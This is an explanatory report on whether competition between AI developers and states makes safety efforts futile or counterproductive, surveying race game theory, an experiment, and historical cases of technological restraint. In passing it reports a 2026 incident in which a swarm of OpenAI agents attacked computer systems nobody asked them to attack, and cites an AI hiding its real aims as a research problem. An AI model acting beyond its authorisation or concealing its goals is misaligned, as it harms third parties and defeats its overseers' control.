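# Can deliberate effort still improve how AI turns out, given competition and a record of failed interventions?

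## What does it mean to say that AI outcomes can or cannot be influenced?

Artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means large models, which are programs that companies train on enormous amounts of text and other data. These models can converse, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. In late 2026 the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, with Chinese firms such as Alibaba competing against them. For at least a decade, some people, including several who run these companies, have tried to make AI turn out well. Some critics argue that these efforts change little because competition between companies and states determines the outcome. Others argue that the efforts have changed a good deal, and for the worse.

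Frontier developers decide how to train a model, what to test it for and when to release it. Governments can require tests, restrict the sale of advanced chips or, in principle, order a shutdown. Philanthropic funders pay for work that companies have little reason to pay for. Safety researchers, many of whom work for developers, look for ways to keep AI systems under control and prevent misuse, and campaigners press companies and governments to act. These groups depend on one another. In November 2026 a mixed group of critics published a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes one signatory, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who claimed that numerous safety groups agreed in private but feared that signing would harm their relationships and future funding. The claim is his alone, and he did not name the groups.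 Companies both ask for regulation and fight it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports developers' pleas for rules, along with a complaint from Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

People who intervene mostly define a better outcome as fewer catastrophes, humans who can still correct or switch off the systems they have built, and benefits that reach many people rather than a few. In May 2023 more than 350 executives and engineers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Ethics Unwrapped's *ethical ai moral judgments swamped by competitive forces* recounts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei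 (2026), warns of loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He also has reason to see harm in delay, because he expects AI to make possible cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived.

Other people doubt the danger, or think it small beside the gains, and would count a slowdown itself as a harm. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that automating every job would produce medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, and that anyone who can hasten this should. They have a stake in this because their company, Mechanize, works towards that automation, but the point doesn't depend on who makes it. Two people could agree on everything an intervention did and still disagree about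 whether it helped, because one sees a year's delay as added safety and the other sees avoidable deaths.

Competition between the leading AI companies in late 2026 is close and fast. In late November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic and OpenAI level on model score and close in value, at about $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion, with annualised revenue of $81 billion and roughly $70 billion. The revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI leaves out the partners' share, according to Minval's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian-language summary of an Economist article. The same summary puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at almost three times Anthropic's. Leads do not last long. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026); Anthropic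 cut the price of its top model by a fifth, and eight days later OpenAI released a rival model at the same price. This was two months after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the gap between what the companies say and do to two causes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, and both were under pressure from the stock market as they prepared to sell shares. Governments have been no keener to slow down. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, while China's Global Times newspaper described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

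### Effects and counterfactuals

In this report, an intervention is a deliberate act meant to improve the outcome of AI development, such as a grant, a research programme, a company policy, a campaign, or a law. Competitive dynamics are the pressure on each company or state to match its rivals' speed, whatever speed it would choose alone. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention. The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. It has a sign (whether the intervention helped or harmed on balance) and a size (by how much).

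An invented case shows why the counterfactual causes most of the trouble. Suppose a foundation pays for a team inside an AI laboratory that hunts for dangerous faults. The team finds several, and the chance that the laboratory's next product causes a serious accident falls from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. But a product with fewer faults is also a product that customers will buy sooner, so the laboratory releases it in January 2029 instead of January 2030. Suppose also that the world is using the time before such products arrive to prepare for them, and that each year of preparation lost adds 3 percentage points to the risk. The grant then changes the risk, in percentage points, by

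−2 + 3t

where t is the number of years by which the grant brought forward the date when the world first had a product of this kind.

The laboratory's release came a year earlier, but t also depends on what its rivals did and would have done without the grant. If the world got the product a full year early, t is 1 and the grant raised the risk by one point. If a rival would have released an equally capable product in March 2029 anyway, the world got it only two months early, so t is one sixth and the grant lowered the risk by a point and a half. If the early release alarmed rivals into hurrying everything they did afterwards, t is more than 1. The grant lowered the risk if t is less than eight months and raised it if t is more. The foundation's files and the laboratory's release notes could look exactly alike in all of these cases, because they don't show what would have been released without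 the grant.

If the laboratory would have hired the same team with its own money, the grant had no effect on either safety or speed. If someone agrees with Barnett and colleagues that earlier is better, the 3 in the formula becomes a negative number and both effects of the grant are good.

### The futility claim

The futility claim is that intervention changes little because competition settles the outcome. It is a claim about size, and it needs something like these premises:

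- Premise 1: Powerful AI promises such large commercial and military gains that some capable company or state will always want to build it quickly.
- Premise 2: When one developer holds back, its rivals take over its customers, staff and investors, and the field moves on at nearly the same speed.
- Premise 3: Nobody can make all the capable developers hold back at once.

Barnett and colleagues give the most forceful version. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. Their main evidence is that inventions tend to come soon after they become possible, and often from several people at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern way of smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues think AI follows the same pattern. Based on chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, they estimate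 that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

This is good evidence that removing one inventor, or one company, rarely matters much. It is weaker evidence about a rule that binds every inventor, since nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult. Barnett and colleagues also cite bans that failed, which bear more directly on such a rule. Their critics focus on this gap. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that emerging technologies follow the money, but points out that regulation shapes where the money is. If he is right, governments partly choose the incentives in Premise 1, so one cannot show that governments are helpless by treating those incentives as fixed. The Cosmos Institute, in a reply to Mechanize, accepts that technological forces are powerful but calls the belief that they decide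 everything closer to faith than to a law of history.

The belief that AI outcomes cannot be influenced affects how developers act even if it is false. Martin finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a conviction that if something can be invented, somebody eventually will invent it. A developer who believes this has little reason to hold back, and its rivals see it continue and take that as confirmation.

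People also give up on intervention because they think there is too little time, a view that is easy to confuse with the futility claim. Hashim and colleagues report that some safety researchers and advocates now expect AI systems that can train their own successors so soon that no legislature could act in time. This argument would fail if development took ten years longer than expected, whereas the futility claim, if true, would hold at any speed. Hashim and colleagues think the despair is premature even if such systems do arrive soon, because Congress can move quickly when it wants to, and a report commissioned by California's governor has recommended that the state take powers to cap such self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns.

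### Whether, when and how

An intervention might change whether a technology ever arrives, when it arrives, or what form it takes and who controls it. Much of the argument about futility goes wrong because evidence about one of these often doesn't settle the others.

There is more agreement about whether powerful AI will arrive than the tone of the debate suggests. Barnett and colleagues think its arrival is inevitable. Amodei (2026) wants development to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he still calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. (He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.) Both disagree with people who want a complete halt. But someone can accept that powerful AI will arrive without accepting any claim about when.

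Barnett and colleagues allow that barriers can delay a technology, but they treat this as a minor concession. In the long run it is minor, since few people a century from now will care whether AI came in 2028 or 2031. Whether it is minor to the people living through those years depends on what they would do with the time. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on safety work. In January 2026 he held, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, but by September he was proposing a plan for one. He gives two reasons for the change: AI systems had begun to speed up the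 building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. These reasons make a slowdown more desirable but no easier to achieve, so his change of mind is weak evidence against the futility claim.

On the form AI takes, Barnett and colleagues argue that we cannot choose to build AI that merely assists workers. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, so they expect the robots to outcompete the person. They may be right, but this argument only concerns how much human labour the technology leaves in place. A fully automated economy might run on systems that their makers had tested thoroughly or hardly at all, with or without safeguards against someone using them to design a pathogen. Either an elected government or one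 company's board might control it. Barnett and colleagues do not try to show that competition settles those matters too, and Amodei's case rests on them. He argues that the odds of AI turning out well are not fixed, because they depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

Control over AI can also change while everything else stays the same. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to who would be in charge of slowing it. He says Anthropic is currently winning that race, and he does not think the industry should police itself. Two plans to slow AI might produce the same models on the same dates and differ only in who made the decisions, and Karpf considers that difference a large part of what is at stake.

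### The backfire claim

The backfire claim is that intervention has made the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been. This is a claim about sign, and the premises are different:

- Premise 1: Some acts meant to make AI safer also made AI development start earlier, go faster or become more of a contest.
- Premise 2: Without those acts, the same acceleration would not have happened anyway at about the same time.
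- Premise 3: The harm from the acceleration is greater than the good the acts did.

Critics' leading example is the founding of the main AI laboratories, in which people worried about AI risk took part. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) says that some of those who warn that AI could end humanity are also among the industry's biggest champions. This is hard to dispute, given who signed the 2023 extinction statement, but it supports only the first premise. It does not show when the products would have arrived if those people had not helped build them.

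Amodei accepts much of the first premise. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a race to the top, is to show that careful practices are workable so that competitors copy them. He says that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. He also accepts the counterfactual test, since he describes the company's founding aim as making the overall risk lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He disagrees with his critics about the weighing in Premise 3. His evidence is largely his own experience. He says that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that a safety practice made them choose Anthropic, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, but Amodei is an interested party, and the benefit would have to be weighed against an acceleration that nobody has measured.

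The futility and backfire claims need different evidence. Testing the futility claim requires looking at how rivals responded to many interventions. It would be evidence for the claim if a company delayed a model and its competitors still shipped theirs on schedule to the same customers, and evidence against it if a law permanently changed how every developer tests its models. The backfire claim has to be argued case by case, using a history of who did what and an estimate of what others would have done in their place. One disastrous grant would not show that grants in general do harm. The two claims may be hard to hold together because the same finding can support one and weaken the other. Proof that a single grant had brought the whole field forward by a year would support the backfire claim, but it would also show that one funder could change the pace of AI development.

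## When does competition push developers to give up safety?

The futility claim depends on an argument about incentives. Taking care slows a developer down, a slower developer loses the race, and so in the end nobody takes care. Researchers have examined this argument using mathematical games, which are simplified situations where each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. These games can't predict what Anthropic or China will do, but to write one down, researchers have to specify how much winning is worth, how bad a disaster would be and what the players know. The argument holds only under some of these assumptions.

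### A race between unequal teams

Much later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team's capability c represents its talent, money and other resources, and ranges from 0 to a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster if the team wins. Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

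A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, set out the equations for this case. The leader would like to take every precaution, but the runner-up limits how many it can afford. If the leader picks a safety level s, the runner-up can still win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, whereas accepting defeat is worth (1 − e)s. It prefers to cut corners if

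s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

So the leader settles at a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or at full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The runner-up never overtakes, but the leader gives up safety because it could.

Bova and colleagues also give a formula for the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Some values from it:

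| Enmity and maximum capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 42% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk because it narrows the average gap between the top two. The risk is lower when differences in skill and resources matter more than the time a team can save by skimping on safety (a high μ).

Information about capabilities also makes things worse, a result *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising in its abstract. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each starts with a one-half chance of winning, and a small cut in safety raises that chance by the same amount. Each team gains by cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 67 per cent, because the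 leader has to limit its precautions to what its lead allows, and that lead is often narrow.

These results depend heavily on enmity, which nobody has measured. Armstrong and colleagues let enmity (e) go as high as 1, where a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster that destroys everything the AI was worth. A company director might hate to lose to a competitor and still think extinction a hundred times worse. With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 0.1, the chance of disaster falls to about 10 per cent.

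### Whether to build at all

Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody builds the AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lets the players choose not to build it. Her game has two players, and a player who builds loses 1. If anyone builds, everything is lost with probability p, in which case each player loses 10. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes 10 from the other. If neither builds, both stay at 0.

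Grace works through an ordinary arms race, where p is 0, a "suicide race", where p is 1, and a case halfway between. For any value of p the expected payoffs are:

- Building alone: 10(1 − p) − 10p − 1, or 9 − 20p.
- Both building: −10p − 1 each.
- Holding back while the other builds: −10, because the player loses 10 to the rival or to the catastrophe.

| Chance of destruction | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the other builds | Neither builds |
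|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | −3 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | 0 |

If the rival holds back, a player does better by building when 9 − 20p > 0, or p < 0.45. If the rival builds, a player does better by building when −10p − 1 > −10, or p < 0.9. Below 0.45, each player does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually have in mind when they call the AI race unstoppable. Between 0.45 and 0.9, the players are in an assurance game, where each wants to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds. Above 0.9, neither has a reason to build.

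An assurance game is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still easily go wrong. If a player believes that its rival will build with probability q, building has the higher expected payoff when q is more than 2 − 0.9/p. When p is 0.5, this threshold is 0.2, so even a player who is 75 per cent sure that its rival will hold back should build. When p is 0.75, the threshold is 0.8, so a player should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to build. How much players must trust each other before they hold back depends heavily on how dangerous they think the technology is.

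The players may also disagree about the danger. If one puts p at 0.2 and the other at 0.6, the optimist builds whatever the other does. The pessimist sees this and builds too, because it expects −7 from building and −10 from standing aside. Two pessimists could have stayed out, so the more optimistic player decides the outcome for both, unless the other thinks destruction is more than 90 per cent likely. The same thing happens if both players put p at 0.6 but each wrongly thinks the other is an optimist.

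Grace says that she made these numbers up, and that human extinction is not ten times as bad as the research costs of building powerful AI. If the loss from destruction is raised to 100 and nothing else changes, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a p of about 0.08 instead of 0.45. Grace puts the median machine-learning researcher's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, which is well inside the prisoner's dilemma with her original numbers but spans the new threshold. The upper threshold stays at 0.9 however bad destruction is, because in this game a second builder adds no danger once a rival has built. Larger stakes can therefore make mutual restraint stable, but they cannot make it safe to hold back alone.

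Grace also tried a richer model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and some of one side's safety work helps the other. In one of her examples, AI that is not aligned with human values has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of being first. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, because half of that work carries over to the opponent and makes its likely victory much less dangerous. Grace does not think these models are very good, and she concludes only that it is far from obvious that racing is in anyone's interest.

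### People playing the race for money

These results depend on players who calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead had people play the part of rival companies. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 338. Most of the rest had timed out or failed a comprehension test. In each round, paired players each chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race ran for at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

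A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the two riskier groups, players who both always chose Unsafe could expect to earn much less than players who both always chose Safe. Over nine rounds, the average length implied by the rules, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. Choosing Unsafe only once was much more tempting, because against a rival who always chose Safe it was enough to win the whole prize. In the 60 per cent group, doing so in a nine-round race carried a 7 per cent risk of a setback.

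From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. The share was 64 per cent in the lowest-risk group and 56 per cent in both the middle and highest-risk groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a maximum risk of 90 per cent would produce more caution than one of 60 per cent, but it did not. A participant's general taste for gambling, which they measured separately, also did not predict how recklessly that person raced.

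The rival's previous move did predict an Unsafe choice. The odds were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe, in an analysis that also accounted for the player's own last move and position. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. The estimates point the other way for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading either as cause and effect.

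Much of this is hard to apply to companies. The participants were strangers playing for a few pounds, with no customers, regulators or reputation to consider. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people outside the company, which should make companies more reckless than the players were. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of Unsafe paying better in each round. It does support one part of the theory, that people are careless partly because others are, but how companies have actually behaved under pressure is better evidence about them.

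### Self-interested states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually all economically relevant areas, can be in a state's own interest. This answers a common objection to any halt in AI development, that a state which stops hands victory to its rival. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for such a prohibition in 2025.

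In this model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The important change from Armstrong and colleagues' model is that the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be much larger than 1, so losing control of the technology can be far worse than losing the race. The results also depend on how far ahead the leading state is and on σ, which measures how uncertain the contest is.

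When two evenly matched states have everything at stake (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas predict that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage (W) falls to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to 0.8. More uncertainty about the contest (σ = 0.2, with W back at 1) has a similar effect, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds less.

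An unequal race can go differently, with the leader pausing while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". If one state's lead is twice as large as the boost that a racer gets over a pausing rival, that state pauses even if its rival races, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard's chance of winning is about 5 per cent if both pause and 18 per cent if it races against a pausing leader, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9. This result counts against the hope that if a country with a comfortable lead stopped, others would follow.

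In this model, a state that pauses can still win the race to superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe, and if both states pause, one of them still wins. The model therefore supports something closer to a slow, careful race than to a prohibition, and it assumes that enough caution brings the risk to zero. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications, including that the model covers a single decision, leaves out other states and treats each government as one rational actor, though elections may reward its leaders for short-term choices.

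The paper argues that the world is getting closer to the point where pausing is the better choice, but does not claim that it has got there. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence reflects public and expert worry, whereas the model depends on how heads of government weigh losing control of AI against losing the race. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown suggests that at least one of them still puts the race first.

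### Rules that help and rules that hurt

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when it would be a mistake for a regulator to step in to reduce the risks of competition. They modelled which strategies spread when developers copy whatever is doing well, as firms might copy a successful rival, instead of working out the best strategy themselves. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start out careful and then match what their competitor did in the previous round. Ignoring safety saves money and time, but it brings a risk r that the developer loses all its gains.

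In a race that will end soon, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as cautious ones but lose their gains with probability r, universal carelessness yields an expected 1.5(1 − r) times the benefit of universal caution. Carelessness is therefore better in the model when r is below about 0.33. Developers are careless in this range, and a rule that forced them to take precautions would reduce the total benefit. When r is above about 0.78, carelessness is so risky that caution spreads without a rule. Regulation helps only between these two values, where everyone would be better off with caution but imitation spreads carelessness. With more developers, this middle range grows until it includes the whole range where caution would have spread by itself.

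When the prize is far off, day-to-day earnings matter most. Cautious developers tend to do well, and they can end up more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues therefore reverse their advice and would have policymakers encourage some risk-taking.

This result is limited as an argument against regulation because the model measures benefit as the developers' average gain. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts other developers as well as the one that caused it, but that version still leaves out the public. Counting the public's losses would make regulation worthwhile at lower levels of risk. Even with those losses counted, a rule can do nothing, or do harm, if it rests on a wrong guess about how near the prize is or how large the risk is.

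### What an intervention would have to change

Experts on these dangers seem to think competition can be influenced. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with cyberattacks and weapons at the top of a list of 24 risks. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They put the chance at 7 per cent with "pragmatic" countermeasures, one of the largest drops for any risk.

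Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it. When all of them could name their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not in the top five. The fall to 7 per cent is also weaker evidence against the futility claim than it seems, because Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume that companies and governments were making the effort, and left each expert to imagine what that effort would be. Someone who believes competition will prevent any serious effort could accept both numbers.

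The games show what a deliberate effort would have to change, such as the players' estimate of the danger. Grace's thresholds imply that shifting this estimate may achieve nothing for a long time and then a great deal, and that the person to persuade is the most optimistic one who is able to build. Another warning to people who are already worried changes little, but a demonstration that convinces a sceptical rival could change both players' choices.

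In an assurance game, an intervention can work by raising each side's confidence that the other is holding back. A treaty with inspections might do this. Grace points out that people often coordinate without a treaty, either because they have similar reasons to avoid something, as with eating sand, or because a social norm punishes those who do it. If AI is as dangerous as some fear, she argues, good information could produce much of the restraint needed, and separate national laws could together restrain development worldwide, provided governments in different places saw the same danger. She thinks several valuable technologies have been slowed in roughly this way. The argument is persuasive where players believe the danger is high. In a prisoner's dilemma, good information is not enough, because a well-informed player still gains by building, so somebody has to change the payoffs.

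One way to change the payoffs is to shrink the gap between winning and losing. Bova and colleagues model a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits. In the two-team race with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, if both teams pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well (in the model's terms, they regard the money going there as 20 per cent as bad as a disaster), each behaves as though its enmity were 0.56. The chance of disaster falls from 67 to 45 per cent, and each team's expected payoff more than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.36, because there is much more likely to be a prize. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody gives up an advantage by signing first. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement is a weakness, since a company that had just won might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.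 Penalties for unsafe conduct change the payoffs more directly, if inspectors can detect it.

For some of the other quantities, it isn't even clear whether more or less is safer. A longer lead lets the front-runner take more care in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in Roussel and colleagues' model it can leave a laggard racing against a leader who has paused. Publishing how capable each developer's systems are could intensify a close race, while publishing whether each developer keeps to its safeguards could reassure the others in an assurance game, and a single audit might reveal both. The effect of adding a competitor is also uncertain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team to a race between two total enemies raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 75 per cent, which is the simplest version of the claim that founding new laboratories backfires. But every team in that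 model has the same enmity and makes the same trade-off between speed and safety, so it cannot represent a company whose founders enter the race because they expect to be more careful than the others.

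## Have rivals ever held back from a powerful technology?

The games suggest that rivals hold back under some conditions and race under others. We can check this against history, because people have faced similar choices about guns, biological weapons and atomic bombs. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has used that history to make perhaps the most developed argument that competition wins in the end. He was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race his theory describes.

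### Dafoe's argument from competition

Earlier theorists such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul wrote about technology almost as a force with its own direction, which people serve whether they like it or not. Historians who then studied particular inventions objected that they found no such force, only people choosing between designs. They used "technological determinism" mainly as a criticism of the view that technology follows a course people don't control and reshapes society along the way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe defends a version of determinism that needs no mysterious force. He accepts that a new technology only opens a door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

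Competition can spread a technology in a way that resembles natural selection. Suppose several neighbouring societies learn of a new weapon or a cheaper way to make goods. Each can ignore it at first. If one adopts it and grows richer or stronger, some of the others copy it, and those that refuse lose trade, land or people to the adopter. In time, most of the societies that remain use the technology, even if nobody wanted that outcome. Rulers and company directors can foresee these losses and adopt the technology early, so it can spread without an actual war or bankruptcy.

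Dafoe calls this theory military-economic adaptationism. People's tastes and culture still matter a good deal, but only in choosing among ways of living that can survive economic and military competition. Dafoe acknowledges that the theory is hard to test, because people adopt technologies in anticipation of competition. A government that buys a weapon because it fears its neighbour looks much like one that buys it because its leaders admire military greatness.

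Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had openly chosen the less competitive path, and found one in Japan. For more than two centuries, the Tokugawa shoguns kept most foreigners out and restricted firearms. In his account, they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Historians dispute how complete this was, since many villagers kept guns to protect their crops from animals. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannons, gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. The shogunate fell within 15 years, and its successors set out to learn all they could from Western industry.

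Japan's choice lasted a very long time, which might encourage someone who wants to delay a technology by two years. It ended when a stronger power decided to overrule it, as Dafoe's theory predicts. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that the sea gave Japan the freedom to make this choice and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less of it. The leading AI developers have no such protection from their rivals, because a customer can switch from one to another in an afternoon.

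Dafoe thinks that determinism holds better over large scales of time and place than over small ones. Researchers who study a single invention tend to conclude that individual decisions mattered, while those who study centuries tend to conclude that they didn't. He compares this to studying water, where someone watching ripples will explain them by the wind or thrown stones and miss the Moon's effect on the whole sea. Similarly, wars are rare in any one place and decade, but over several centuries nearly every society has faced one. AI is hard to place on this scale. The decisions that worry people cover only a few years, which should leave room for choice, but the competition is worldwide and unusually fast, which should make the pressure arrive sooner.

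Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, is more sceptical about how much competition can explain. In *No True Scotland*, an essay on which past societies count as evidence about technology, he grants that competition can play a large role but warns of survivorship bias. If historians mostly study the societies that lasted, the technology they find will look like the kind that wins. Some advanced states fell to rivals with simpler technology, and others depended on supply chains so complex that a drought or bad harvest could bring them down. Peoples without central bureaucracies sometimes prospered beside empires and left few traces. These points weaken Dafoe's argument as a rule about all of history, but they matter less for the case of Japan, where steamships plainly decided the outcome.

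Dafoe thinks deliberate effort can still make a difference. He believes the character and ideas of a few people matter greatly at turning points, which is one reason he gives for joining DeepMind, where he could advise its leaders. He also sees more room for choice before a society has invested heavily in one direction. A city built around the car, for instance, is hard to adapt for pedestrians. He adds that military competition has declined in the modern era and that the world shares more of a common culture, though a claim that a country is falling behind an adversary can still influence its politics.

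Another possibility is to change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, people could have invented the seat belt before the car, so that it was ready when cars spread. Dafoe thinks this idea is important but often impractical, because someone has to find two workable paths and then predict where each would lead. Finding even one is hard enough that investors would pay a lot to know of it. He still considers AI safety research a good bet if researchers choose problems the market would not solve in time. His example is an AI system that hides its real aims, a problem that might appear only when systems are already powerful.

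### Technologies that nobody pursued

*Paths Untaken*, an earlier essay by Maas (Verfassungsblog, 2022), collects cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that had seemed promising, and often inevitable. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up plans for "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Maas has said his wider survey contains about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more investigation.

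He argues that even a long list probably leaves out many cases. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed to stop them, but a weapon that nobody built gets little mention, if anyone recorded it at all. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, so they don't count the decision to abandon it as restraint.

This is a good reason not to treat the technologies around us as a fair sample, but the list can also overstate how often people have held back. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring, but electric cars' short battery range would have hurt sales anyway. If a technology failed because of its cost or performance, its failure doesn't show that people can resist a more competitive one. Maas recognises that motives are hard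 to separate, and finds only a few cases where the decision seems to reflect real concern about risk, treaty commitments, a country's reputation or public pressure.

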